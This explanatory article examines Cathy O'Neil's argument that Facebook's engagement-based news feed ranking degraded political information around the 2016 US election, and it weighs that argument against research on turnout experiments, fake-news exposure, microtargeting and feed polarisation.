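# Cathy O'Neil on Facebook's News Feed and the 2016 US Election

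## What O'Neil said about the news feed and the election

Facebook's news feed is the personalised list of posts that a user sees on opening the site. Software chooses and orders the posts, favouring those likely to draw engagement, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent. After Donald Trump defeated Hillary Clinton in the November 2016 US presidential election, a public argument began over whether the feed had affected the result. Critics said it had spread fake news, meaning fabricated stories presented as journalism, and had shown voters little beyond what they already believed. According to a book chapter on the publisher O'Reilly's website, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed and argued that such stories were a tiny proportion of what people shared.

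The mathematician Cathy O'Neil was one of the critics. She has a doctorate from Harvard, according to TIME's author page *Cathy O'Neil*, and taught at Barnard College before joining the hedge fund D. E. Shaw, where she worked as an analyst through the 2008 crash. She left the fund in 2011, became a data scientist, and later founded ORCAA, a company that audits algorithms.

O'Neil's case against the news feed changed between her 2016 book and an opinion column in November 2017. Before the election, she worried that Facebook might misuse its power over voters. Afterward, she argued that the feed's normal operation was doing the damage, without anyone intending it.

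### How the feed ranks a post

In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, O'Neil (2016) used a hypothetical petition to explain how Facebook ranks posts. If she posted a petition on her Facebook page calling for tougher rules on harmful algorithms, the software would estimate how likely it was to appeal to each friend. It would base these estimates on records such as whether the friend often signs and shares petitions or scrolls past them, and whether they tend to click on O'Neil's posts. It would then use the estimates to place the petition in each friend's feed, often so low that the friend would never reach it. A chronological feed would show the newest posts first, regardless of these estimates.

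O'Neil cites a 2013 survey by Karrie Karahalios, a researcher at the University of Illinois, which found that 62 percent of people did not know Facebook adjusted the feed. They believed whatever they posted went immediately to all their friends.

In *Facebook's Algorithm vs. Democracy*, a commentary for the PBS science series NOVA, O'Neil wrote that Facebook ranks posts by engagement because engagement brings in money. The company's data scientists try to keep each person on the platform longer, and more engagement yields more data for selling advertisements. Clicks, likes and comments count as success whatever the quality of the conversation. "Facebook does not optimize for truth, for learning, or for civil conversation," she wrote. People share engaging posts more, and the software then finds more posts like them, which may be photographs of a best friend's newborn or a gripping article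 from a source nobody has heard of.

### Opacity, scale and damage

O'Neil uses the term "weapon of math destruction", or WMD, for a mathematical model that is opaque, widely used and harmful (*Weapons of Math Destruction*, paperback edition, O'Neil, 2017). Her example is the LSI-R, a questionnaire that scores prisoners on their risk of reoffending. It is opaque because prisoners cannot see how their answers produce the score, and it is widely used, in at least twenty-one states. It does harm because it asks about family, friends and neighbourhood, details that a court would not admit as evidence, and judges in some states use the scores to guide their sentences. A model can be a WMD even if its developers meant well. O'Neil accepts that those who developed the LSI-R in the 1990s wanted to make sentencing more even-handed.

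She also examines what models measure. Baseball statisticians use balls, strikes and hits, which directly affect who wins. The builders of WMDs usually lack data on the behaviour they care about, so they use a proxy that is easy to measure, such as a person's postcode in place of their likelihood of repaying a loan. Every model also includes a definition of success, and O'Neil warns that in business, profit easily becomes a proxy for truth.

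An example in the book's introduction seems to conflict with what O'Neil later wrote about Facebook. To show what healthy feedback looks like, she imagines Amazon recommending lawn-care books to teenage girls. Clicks would plummet, and engineers would adjust the algorithm until it got things right. Her argument about the news feed, however, requires that a system can learn from clicks quickly and accurately and still go wrong, because a click does not measure what matters. The two positions are compatible because Amazon wants to sell books, and a click is decent evidence of a likely sale but much poorer evidence that somebody has learned anything about a candidate.

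### Before the vote

The book came out almost exactly two months before the election. A review in the journal *Present Tense* called O'Neil "unintentionally prophetic" about Facebook. Chapter 10, on civic life, is more guarded than that suggests.

O'Neil asked whether Facebook could game the political system by adjusting its algorithm and shaping the news people see. When she wrote, about two-thirds of American adults had a Facebook profile. They spent thirty-nine minutes a day on the site, only four minutes less than they spent socialising face to face, and nearly half of them relied on it for at least some of their news. Facebook's own researchers had run experiments on users' turnout and mood, and O'Neil took the results as proof that the company could affect how people felt and whether they voted.

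O'Neil anticipates the reply that newspapers have always had this sort of power. Editors can sway elections by choosing what goes on the front page and how to describe a war or an arrest. But when the *New York Times* or CNN covers a story, everyone can see those choices and dispute them. On Facebook, each person sees only a private selection, and the people who designed it stay out of sight, like the Wizard of Oz. This distinction is fair, but it concerns accountability, not the size of the influence.

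"I wouldn't yet call Facebook or Google's algorithms political WMDs," O'Neil writes, because she has no evidence that the companies are using their networks to cause harm. She also sees no reason to think that Facebook's social scientists are gaming the political system, and describes most of them as serious academics. But she adds that the potential for abuse is vast.

The feed met two of O'Neil's three criteria for a WMD, opacity and scale, but not the third, proven damage. However, she applies a stricter test to Facebook than she did to the LSI-R. She counted that questionnaire as a WMD even though nobody intended it to hurt prisoners, but she withholds the label from Facebook because she doesn't find the company deliberately using its network to do harm. She barely discusses in the chapter whether the feed might do harm as a by-product of selling advertisements.

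### "Engagement proxy madness"

O'Neil wrote about Facebook's part in the election nine days after the vote, in *Facebook should hire me to audit their algorithm* (2016), a post on her blog, mathbabe. Three explanations of that part were circulating. The first was that fake news had confused people. The second was that political advertisements had worked, and had worked better for Trump than for Clinton. The third was that the filter bubble, the narrowing of what people see when software selects content that fits their existing tastes and views, had made voters so partisan that personality and conspiracy theories crowded out policy.

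O'Neil thought "all of the above" was probably the most accurate answer, but she saw the filter bubble as underlying the other explanations. In her view, fake news and conspiracy theories were its extreme products. Misleading headlines, stripped of context, filled a broad middle ground between these and sound reporting, and their effect built up over time.

The mechanism she proposed, which she named "engagement proxy madness", goes like this:

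1. People click on junk. They may claim to want real news, but they open celebrity gossip and "like" memes that flatter their beliefs.
2. Facebook treats those clicks and likes as proxies for interest. The company has no commercial reason to dig into what people want in the longer term.
3. The feed fills with more of the same, "the media equivalent of junk food".
4. Publishers adapt. Because Facebook dominates advertising in the media, newspapers turn out clickbait to win a little of the revenue, and so there is more junk to click on.

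O'Neil gives the example of a woman who is close to diabetic and trying to cut down on sugar, but sees M&M's everywhere she looks. Each time she eats one under stress, invisible nerds exclaim that she actually wants M&M's. They are right that she eats them, but they mistake a weakness she wishes she didn't have for a preference. O'Neil says the M&M's stand for listicles.

O'Neil thought the original aim, to fill the feed with things people would like to see, was a pretty good one, and she did not blame the problem on bad intentions. In her account, it went wrong as imperfect proxies tend to when an influential model depends on them. She proposed a modest remedy, which was to improve the proxies if measurement confirmed the problem.

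Readers objected in the comments. Gordon Henderson pointed out that the M&M's example involves a goal hardly anyone disputes, avoiding diabetes, while leisure reading has no such goal. He asked who would decide what was good for people if O'Neil edited the feed. Another reader said that people who stress-eat M&M's really do want them at that moment, and nobody is forcing them. Paul Schäfer asked why a person's long-term, reasonable preferences should count as the true ones. He suggested that perhaps the world is terrible and thinking is hard, and people would rather not read serious news, in which case Facebook is serving its customers exactly as it should.

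Two unsigned replies in the thread support O'Neil. In one, the commenter grants that the stress-eater wants the M&M but says the same person would probably prefer not to spend all day surrounded by them. In the other, responding to a reader who found the whole idea paternalistic, the commenter argues that Facebook is already steering people somewhere and cannot be told to do nothing, "because they always have a default".

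The point about defaults is correct but limited. Every order of posts favours something; newest-first favours people who post a lot. The present ranking already imposes somebody's choice, so doing the same is no objection to a new one. But this doesn't answer Henderson's question, because somebody still has to say what the better choice is, and "improve the proxies" doesn't specify what the improved proxies should stand for.

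Schäfer's comment contains a better defence of O'Neil than either reply does. Schäfer allowed that an informed electorate might be a public good, and a company that ignores public goods will not supply it unless forced to. On this argument, O'Neil's complaint doesn't depend on what readers truly want, because everyone could get exactly the feed they like and voters could still know too little to choose well.

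O'Neil wrote on mathbabe, "I have very little evidence that the above story is true," beyond her own feed, which felt more and more like an echo chamber, and the hyper-partisanship she saw around her. She acknowledged that something else might have caused the hyper-partisanship. She could not check because Facebook kept its data private, so she offered to audit the company and measure the effect. A commenter called Lars replied that blaming the election on Facebook rumours without evidence was itself a form of rumour. His criticism is harsh given O'Neil's caveat, but it reasonably describes the theory when it is repeated without that caveat.

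### Newspapers, bubbles and the NOVA commentary

Three weeks later, O'Neil's tone was firmer. On 8 December 2016 she announced her NOVA commentary in the mathbabe post *Facebook, the FBI, D&S, and Quartz* (2016), summing it up as "Facebook is winning." The commentary opens by stating that Facebook has for several years been taking part, unintentionally, in the erosion of democracy. She had no better evidence than in chapter 10 that the company meant harm, but her argument no longer depended on intent.

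In the PBS piece, O'Neil explains why she blames Facebook even when bad information comes from bad news organisations. She says newspapers, even large ones like the *New York Times*, depend on Facebook for traffic and would lose much of their readership without it. To get that traffic, they put Facebook's "share" button on their pages. The button carries code that gives Facebook data about the papers' readers, which strengthens Facebook's position as a seller of targeted advertising. The papers also have an incentive to run whatever people click and share most, which often isn't quality journalism in the traditional sense.

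O'Neil concedes that the old press was imperfect, but she argues that a newspaper's income used to depend on its reputation for getting facts right, while a fake news site built for Facebook faces no such pressure. The feed gives equal standing to a real *Washington Post* report and an invented story from AmericanNews.com. Facebook had begun to vet content by then, but O'Neil expected it to rely on algorithms and user reports, both of which bad actors can game.

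O'Neil now offered two pieces of evidence for the filter bubble. One was a *Guardian* experiment that asked people to exchange feeds with the other political side for a while. One participant compared the experience to waterboarding, and another had not known that positive coverage of Hillary Clinton existed. People on both sides concluded that the other side was getting wrong information, and one said it was "like reading a book by a fool". In her November post, O'Neil had made the stronger claim that a recent feed-swapping experiment confirmed the filter bubble theory.

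Reactions like these suggest that the two camps were reading very different things, but they do not show why. The cause could be Facebook's ranking or the friends people choose. In the same commentary, O'Neil writes that users keep their friendships narrow, unfriend those who disagree and share stories without checking them. Because the swap changed the whole feed, it cannot separate the software's contribution from the user's. The waterboarding remark is also evidence against any simple cure, since seeing the other side's posts did not make them persuasive.

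The second piece of evidence was the *Wall Street Journal*'s "Blue Feed, Red Feed", a site that showed what liberal and conservative Facebook environments contained. According to the O'Reilly chapter, the *Journal* built it with Facebook's own research data on users' political preferences, which is a firmer basis than a handful of impressions. Still, the site was designed to contrast two political environments, so it was bound to show a contrast, and it doesn't show how many people had a feed like either one.

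O'Neil ends her commentary by appealing to the public good. She writes that democracy needs elections, voters, candidates and an informed public, and that an informed public is becoming hard to sustain. This argument is close to the one in Schäfer's comment and stronger than the one about the M&M's, but it is also harder to prove. She would have to show that voters knew less because of the feed, and neither piece of evidence measures what anyone knew.

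### Microtargeting and the texts of 2017

Political microtargeting is advertising that sends different messages to small groups chosen using personal data. Unlike ranking, it involves a campaign that writes the message, picks the audience and pays. In the same chapter that stopped short of calling Facebook's algorithm a WMD, O'Neil had called political microtargeting one, describing it as "vast, opaque, and unaccountable".

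O'Neil explained how campaigns target voters by comparing it to supermarket marketing. Before joining Barack Obama's re-election campaign, the data scientist Rayid Ghani had grouped shoppers by their buying habits, so that a store could save money by sending coupons only to people who might switch brands. Swing voters are similar to those shoppers. A campaign interviews several thousand people in depth, learns what influences each type, and then searches consumer databases for millions of others with similar profiles.

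O'Neil worries that nobody outside a targeted group sees the message. In 2015, Ted Cruz's presidential campaign ran web advertisements about Israel's security that were visible only inside the Las Vegas hotel where the Republican Jewish Coalition was meeting. Reporters could once catch contradictory promises by following a candidate from town to town. O'Neil wrote for PBS that a reporter would now need convincing false profiles, each with its own purchasing records, address and voting history, and that creating even one would take an enormous amount of work.

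The book gives a mixed account of how well microtargeting works. O'Neil concedes that some microtargeters sell "little more than snake oil" and that campaigns still spent 75 percent of their media budgets on television. Yet she says that successful microtargeting partly explains why, in a 2015 survey, more than 43 percent of Republicans believed Obama was a Muslim. A survey of beliefs cannot show where they came from, and she gives no evidence linking this belief to targeted messages.

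By the summer of 2017, O'Neil's focus had shifted to advertising. In an interview published on 21 August, DW's *Algorithms are 'existential threat,' says Cathy O'Neil* (2017), she described campaigns gathering groups of 30 to 40 people from a single marketing category and asking about their politics. Opinions within a category are fairly stable, so a campaign only needs to know which category a voter belongs to. Instead of asking voters directly, as pollsters used to, the new methods infer their opinions from clicks, purchases and friendships. O'Neil said these inferences are often accurate, which she considers part of the danger because people stop asking questions once they hear that an algorithm is accurate. In her view, a campaign can know its voters very well and use that knowledge to send them propaganda.

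O'Neil had described a badly chosen proxy, but nine months later she told DW that the threat was existential "in a certain sense". When the interviewer asked to whom, she named the concepts of evidence and a shared reality.

Penguin Random House (2017) issued the paperback of O'Neil's book on 5 September with a new afterword. She begins it with the failed election forecasts, which people had kept refreshing in the nights before the vote. She explains that forecasters combine many polls and use past election cycles to work out which ones predicted well. Standard Big Data models, by contrast, can update overnight or within hours. Facebook's ranking updates this quickly, which helps to explain how a poor proxy could reshape a feed so fast.

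O'Neil began writing for Bloomberg View, an opinion site, in January 2017. Her first column there, which she announced on mathbabe, was "If Fake News Fools You, It Can Fool Robots, Too". "Maybe Facebook Is Broken" appeared in the second week of November, a year after the election, with the subtitle "How can you stop people from sharing biased and misleading stuff?" (O'Neil, 2017, *Bloomberg View*). The better proxies she had proposed the year before would change what the software promotes, but they would not stop users from sharing such stories with one another.

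## Whether Facebook changed the 2016 result

The argument over Facebook and Trump's victory conflates three claims: that Facebook could sway an election, that false stories on the site reached many voters, and that Facebook decided this election. The first two could both be true even if the third is false.

O'Neil believes that Facebook could sway an election. Before the vote, she wrote that a single Facebook algorithm on Election Day "could not only change the balance of Congress but also decide the presidency", a passage quoted in the *Book Review* in *Present Tense*. She also holds that false stories thrive on the site, though she never estimates how many people read them. She does not say that Facebook elected Trump, but she comes close in her PBS commentary, where she compares the estimated 340,000 extra voters produced by a Facebook voting reminder in 2010 with the 80,000 votes that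 decided the 2016 election.

### Zuckerberg's denial

Two days after the election, Zuckerberg said at the Techonomy conference that it was "a pretty crazy idea" to think fake news on Facebook had influenced the vote in any way. He said that there was little fake news on the site, that voters decide based on their lived experience, and that it showed a "profound lack of empathy" to assume people backed Trump only because they had seen a false story. He also asked why there would be fake news on one side and not the other (Poynter, 2016). That weekend he added that more than 99 percent of what people saw on Facebook was authentic and that hoaxes were "extremely unlikely" to have changed the outcome (Fortune, 2016).

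The remark was apparently not improvised. According to BuzzFeed News' *Mark Zuckerberg's "Dismissive" Election Comment Wasn't A Mistake*, Elliot Schrage, Facebook's head of communications and policy, had tried out a version of it the day before at a gathering of public relations people. Facebook replied that Schrage had only meant it was too early to draw conclusions.

In September 2017 Zuckerberg took back the word "crazy", calling it dismissive. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg explains post-election comments he now 'regrets'* (2017) quotes the same statement, in which he still maintained that Facebook's broader impact, including "helping millions of people vote", had "played a far bigger role in this election" than misinformation. But if Facebook helped millions of people vote, it can affect elections, as O'Neil had said.

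Zuckerberg's 99 percent figure is weak evidence, because a small share of content can still have a large effect. Sceptics have a better argument, which is that a false story could change the result only if it reached somebody in one of a few states who would otherwise have voted differently, and outweighed everything else that person knew. Persuasion of this kind rarely works. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) cites a meta-analysis of 49 field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact was zero.

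### The "I Voted" experiments

The best evidence that Facebook can affect an election concerns turnout. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that randomly divided every adult American who opened Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the congressional elections, into three groups. About 60 million people saw a message at the top of the news feed encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the faces, and a control group of 613,000 saw no message.

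Of those who saw their friends' faces, 20.04 percent clicked the button, compared with 17.96 percent of those who saw the message alone. O'Neil reports these percentages and warns that nobody can be sure the people who clicked actually voted. She then writes that "assuming they did", the researchers arrived at 340,000 extra voters. This is mistaken, because Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records and based the 340,000 on those records. People who saw the faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than the control group, less than a fifth of the gap in clicks. The message without faces had no measurable effect on turnout. If the researchers had counted clicks as votes, they would have attributed more than a million extra voters to the faces, before considering any effect on friends.

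The estimate is more reliable than O'Neil suggests, but not very precise. The standard error on the 0.39 points is 0.17, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.7. Only 60,000 of the 340,000 voters responded to the message directly. The researchers estimate that the other 280,000 voted because a close friend had seen it. That figure is based on an effect of 0.224 points per close friend, when chance alone could have produced up to 0.174.

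In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. They tested the banner at the top of the page separately from the feed stories that told users a friend had voted. About 96 percent of users were eligible for both and 1 percent for neither. Among 15 million users matched to voting records, the raw difference in turnout was 0.17 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Adjusting for who had voted in 2010 raised it to 0.24 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44). The researchers estimated a total of 270,000 extra voters, 90,000 mobilized directly and 180,000 through friends.

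O'Neil concludes from the 2010 experiment that Facebook can influence politics "by tweaking its algorithm and selecting the news that we see". The experiments don't show that, because they tested a reminder to vote rather than the selection of articles about the candidates. Of the things Jones and colleagues tested, the stories inside the feed were the most similar to ranking. Their estimated effect was 0.10 points, and the true effect could easily be zero. The banner had a detectable effect on the friends of people who saw it, but the stories did not.

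Facebook employees co-wrote both papers, and Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2026) write in *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* that they know of no independent replication. They built a simulated Facebook called Doodlebook and analysed data from 534 people who scrolled through 30 posts on it. Half also saw three reminders to vote in a special election. The reminders increased people's stated intention to vote, by over 40 percent under certain conditions. Bond and colleagues found an effect of only a fraction of a percentage point, and the gap probably reflects the difference between intending to vote and voting more than it reflects Facebook's power. More usefully, Epstein, Newland and colleagues argue that a campaign can answer a rival's billboard with one of its own but can't counter a message from Facebook in the same way, because it can't send messages as Facebook.

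### 340,000 voters and three states

The 340,000 in O'Neil's comparison is over four times 80,000, but it was spread across the whole country. The 80,000 votes were Trump's combined lead in Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and Clinton needed all three states to win.

About 137 million people voted in 2016, so 340,000 extra voters would be about one for every 400 votes cast. The table distributes the extra voters at that rate. It also gives the result if Facebook had shown the reminder only to Clinton's supporters. That would roughly halve the number of extra voters, because half the users wouldn't see the reminder.

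| State | Votes cast | Share of the 340,000 | Reminder to Clinton's side only | Trump's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.8 million | 12,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| Wisconsin | 3.0 million | 7,000 | 4,000 | 23,000 |
| Pennsylvania | 6.2 million | 15,000 | 8,000 | 44,000 |

A neutral reminder brings out voters on both sides. If the 12,000 extra voters in Michigan had split as the rest of the state did, they would have added fewer than 30 votes to Trump's lead. If they had favored Clinton by 60 to 40, she would have gained a net 2,400 votes, far fewer than Trump's lead of 11,000. Even if only Clinton's supporters had seen the reminder, she would still have lost all three states.

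These figures may be too low. Bond and colleagues counted only users whom they could match to a voting record, and effectively assumed that the reminder had no effect on anyone else. If everyone had responded equally, the total would be nearly four times larger. A one-sided reminder would then have produced about 23,000 votes in Michigan, enough for Clinton to win the state, but only 14,000 in Wisconsin and 29,000 in Pennsylvania, too few to win either. Facebook had also grown. In the 13 states that both experiments used, the number of matched users who logged in on Election Day rose from 6.3 million in 2010 to 10.2 million in 2012. Increasing the estimates by the same proportion would roughly tie Wisconsin and put Clinton ahead in Pennsylvania.

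A single reminder could therefore have reversed the 2016 result only if every generous assumption held at once, and one of them looks doubtful, because the estimated total fell between 2010 and 2012 even as Facebook grew. Concentrating on the three states would not have helped, since the table already assumes that nearly all users there saw the message. Facebook would have had to choose users by their politics, and probably remind them more than once. There is no evidence that it did.

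O'Neil's general claim is easier to defend for a closer election. Bond and colleagues mention Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly 6 million. At the rate in the table, a reminder to one side's supporters would have added about 7,000 votes there.

### How many people saw false stories

In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) collected 156 election stories that fact-checkers or BuzzFeed had identified as false in the three months before the vote. Facebook users had shared the 115 pro-Trump stories a total of 30 million times and the 41 pro-Clinton stories 7.6 million times. The imbalance undermines Zuckerberg's suggestion that fake news would help both sides alike, though Allcott and Gentzkow warn that fact-checkers may have examined more right-wing claims.

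Shares are not readers, so they estimated exposure in three ways:

- Assuming 20 visits for every share, which they consider the top of the plausible range, the stories drew 760 million visits, or about three per American adult.
- Web traffic data showed 159 million visits to 65 fake news sites in the month around the election, or 0.64 per adult. Only about half the articles on those sites were false.
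- In a survey of 1,208 adults after the election, about 15 percent remembered seeing a typical false headline. But about 14 percent also "remembered" headlines that the researchers had made up. The small difference implies that the average adult saw and remembered about one false story.

None of these methods counts headlines that people scrolled past without clicking and then forgot. This is a serious omission for Facebook, where people see many more headlines than they open.

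Guess and colleagues combined a survey with the browsing records of 2,525 people from 7 October to 14 November 2016, and checked the records against a list of 490 untrustworthy sites. They estimate that 44.3 percent of American adults visited at least one such site, but that these visits made up about 6 percent of the news articles people read. The fifth of people with the most conservative news habits made 62 percent of the visits, and in the most conservative tenth, 89 percent preferred Trump to Clinton. About four in ten people who visited an untrustworthy site also read something on a fact-checking site, but it was rarely about the story they had seen. Of 111 people who had read an article that a fact-checker had specifically debunked, three saw the debunking.

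Facebook helped send people to these sites. It was among the last three pages visited in the thirty seconds before 15.1 percent of visits to untrustworthy articles, compared with 5.9 percent for ordinary news articles. The pattern was reversed for Google, at 3.3 and 6.2 percent. Heavy Facebook users were also much more likely to visit untrustworthy sites. Among Clinton's supporters, 45.7 percent of the heaviest users visited an untrustworthy conservative site, compared with 16.5 percent of the lightest. Some of that gap may exist because heavy Facebook users spend more time online generally. The records cover only desktop and laptop browsing, so they leave out phones and whatever people read inside the feed.

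Later work suggests that 2016 was a high point for exposure to untrustworthy websites. Moore and Dahlke (2023) studied the 2020 election with a list of such sites more than three times as long, and still found less exposure. Bruns (2026), in *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites*, reports a conference talk in which Dahlke extended the comparison to 2024. The share of people visiting at least one such site fell from 44 percent in 2016 to 26 percent in 2020 and 16 percent in 2024, while Facebook's share of referrals dropped from 16 percent to 3 percent.

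False stories reached many voters in 2016, but most of those voters read very few of them, and those who read many were mostly Trump supporters already.

### Whether the stories changed votes

Allcott and Gentzkow decline to say whether fake news decided the election, but they calculate how persuasive it would have had to be. They borrow an estimate that one extra television advertisement shifts vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points, or 2 voters in 10,000. Trump won Wisconsin by about 0.8 points, so reversing that result would have required moving nearly 40 voters in 10,000 from Trump to Clinton. If each adult saw about one false story, that story would have needed to be about twenty times as persuasive as a television advertisement.

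A fabricated story can be more surprising than any advertisement, so it might also sway more voters. One of the most popular claimed that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump, and as Allcott and Gentzkow note, a voter who believed it would have had good reason to reconsider their vote. But their calculation also counts readers whose votes the stories were unlikely to change, because they did not believe what they read or were voting for Trump anyway. The calculation makes a decisive effect look unlikely but does not rule one out.

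Direct attempts to measure the effect have been too imprecise to settle whether it changed the result. Guess and colleagues looked for a link between visiting untrustworthy conservative sites and changes in how people voted. They could only rule out effects of ten percentage points or more on support for Trump and nine or more on turnout, but less than one point separated the candidates in each of the three states.

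In *A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2018) reasoned that if the internet had helped Trump, he should have gained most among people who used it. They compared his vote with Mitt Romney's in 2012, using face-to-face interviews from a long-running national survey. The Republican share rose by 8 points among people who did not use the internet and fell by 4 among those who did. Two other measures of online activity showed the same pattern.

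This is evidence against the view that the internet carried Trump to victory, but the confidence intervals are wide and all include zero. Boxell and colleagues acknowledge that the inference also depends on assumptions that could fail. People who were never online may have heard online stories through television, and internet users might have turned against Trump even more strongly without the internet. A shift of less than one point would have been enough to change the 2016 result, and it could easily go undetected in data like these.

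Gunther, Beck and Nisbet (2019) reached the opposite conclusion, that false information had a substantial impact. After the election, they surveyed people who said they had voted for Obama in 2012 and found that those who believed false stories about Clinton were less likely to report having voted for her. But the belief may have followed the decision, since a former Obama voter who had already decided against Clinton would find damaging stories about her easier to believe. Guess and colleagues add that a survey taken after the election cannot show that people had heard the claims before they voted.

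Allcott and Gentzkow's invented headlines strengthen this objection. About 8 percent of people said they had seen and believed them, roughly the same proportion as for false stories that had really circulated. Evidently people can report believing a false story that never reached them.

A better design follows the same people through the campaign and records what they saw. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* did this for Russian propaganda accounts by linking repeated surveys to respondents' Twitter feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. Exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. That result covers one set of accounts on a different platform. Outside researchers could not run such a study on Facebook in 2016 because they had no access to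 users' feeds.

### Microtargeting and Cambridge Analytica

Paid advertising might have mattered more than fake news. O'Neil writes in her PBS commentary that Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, paid academics in Britain to collect American voters' Facebook profiles, then used their "likes" to score more than 40 million people on five personality traits. Citing Bloomberg, she writes that the firm used these profiles to "bombard" voters with Facebook advertisements at the end of Trump's campaign. Some of the campaign's advertisements aimed to discourage idealistic white liberals, young women and African Americans from voting. According to O'Reilly, Brad Parscale, who led the campaign's social media work, called such messages "dark posts" and said that "only the people we want to see it, see it".

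This evidence shows what the campaign was trying to do, but not that it kept anyone from voting. O'Neil's source for the suppression plan was a Trump campaign official, who had an interest in making the operation sound formidable. The UK Information Commissioner investigated Cambridge Analytica and reported in 2020 that its methods were mostly standard techniques using widely available technology. She also noted doubts inside the company about how accurate its predictions were.

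In the main study with the opposite finding, Federica Liberini and colleagues used the daily price of Facebook advertising to different audiences to measure how hard the campaigns were competing for them. They combined these prices with survey data and concluded that targeted advertising had persuaded some undecided voters to back Trump and had brought more Republicans out to vote. But price is an imperfect measure of competition between the campaigns, because other advertisers bid for the same audiences. Campaigns also tend to spend most on voters they already expect to influence.

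The two findings are compatible, because the Commissioner's doubts were about personality profiles, whereas Liberini and colleagues studied targeting by gender, location and political leaning, which any campaign could buy directly from Facebook. Clinton's campaign also bought it, and O'Neil describes its advertisements to young people in Ohio and to users in Pennsylvania and Florida whom Facebook had classed as having an African-American "affinity". Russian spending was a tiny share of the total. Facebook said that an entity linked to the Russian government had bought $100,000 of advertisements, as BuzzFeed News reported, while O'Neil puts Facebook's income from targeted political advertising in that election at more than $1 billion.

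## Whether the ranking algorithm divides and misinforms people

O'Neil could be right about the news feed even if Facebook did not change who won in 2016. She argues that ranking by engagement fills the feed with one-sided junk that people would not choose on reflection, and leaves them more divided and less informed. Researchers have since tested parts of this argument and found good evidence that ranking changes what people see, often for the worse. The evidence that it changes what people think is weaker and comes mostly from X, formerly Twitter, rather than Facebook.

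### Friends, ranking and clicks

A feed can become one-sided because a user's friends share mostly one side's news, the software ranks the other side's stories lower, or the user ignores those stories. The feed swap that O'Neil cited in 2016 could not separate these causes. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) could separate them using Facebook's data on 10.1 million American users. It compared the news each person's friends shared with the news that appeared in the feed and the news the person clicked.

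Friends shared much less news from the other side than from their own. Ranking then reduced the other side's share by about 5 percent for conservatives and 8 percent for liberals. People's clicks reduced it by another 17 percent for conservatives and 6 percent for liberals. (The journal's editorial summary gave larger figures, roughly 15 percent for ranking and 70 percent for clicks.) Bakshy and his co-authors concluded that people's choices limited their exposure more than ranking did, and Facebook (2015) announced that the feed was only "slightly more aligned" with a user's own ideology. But by the paper's figures, ranking narrowed what liberals saw slightly more than clicking did.

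Critics had reason for caution, since all three authors were Facebook researchers, as The Journalist's Resource noted, and the company had an interest in the answer. The sample is a bigger problem because it covered only people who had stated their politics on their profiles. They were a small minority of active users and may well click differently from the rest. The study also treats ranking and clicking as separate causes, whereas in O'Neil's account the software learns from clicks. If a conservative skips liberal stories, the software may later hide similar ones, and it is hard to say whether the user or the software is responsible.

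Better data on what people saw came from the 2020 election, when Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, worked with outside academics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) covered all active adult US users and used Facebook's own software to estimate their politics. The median user got 50.4 percent of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 percent from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, so a minority of users were in a sealed bubble. Politics made up only 6.9 percent of the median user's feed, and news 6.7 percent.

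These figures reflect the combined effect of friendships and ranking, so they cannot show how much ranking contributed. González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) compared the political news that people could have seen in their feeds during the same election, the news they were shown, and the news they engaged with. The difference between liberals' and conservatives' news grew at each stage. They also found a large group of news sources with almost exclusively conservative audiences and no liberal equivalent. Most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false circulated in that group. Ranking therefore adds to a division that friendships have already created.

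### What people say they want

O'Neil had no data in 2016 for her argument that clicks are a poor proxy for what people want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing it directly. In February 2023, the researchers recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

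The researchers report differences in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. A shift of 0.1 SD would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up by about four places. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 SD), but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the newest political tweets. The ranked political tweets were also much angrier (0.75 SD). Ranked tweets contained more hostility to the other party, and users said they felt worse about that party after reading them.

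This supports a narrower version of O'Neil's argument. Engagement was a passable proxy for what people wanted from Twitter in general, and ranking by it served them a little better than showing the newest tweets first. But engagement failed as a proxy for what they wanted to see about politics, the subject O'Neil cared about most.

Gordon Henderson asked O'Neil on her blog who would decide what was good for people. In this study the users decided, because Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the user's own party became rarer, while attacks on the other party were about as common as before. A better proxy for what people want could therefore make the filter bubble worse. But the test may not have included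 many civil posts from opponents that users would have welcomed, since there were only about 20 tweets to choose from and half of them had been picked for engagement.

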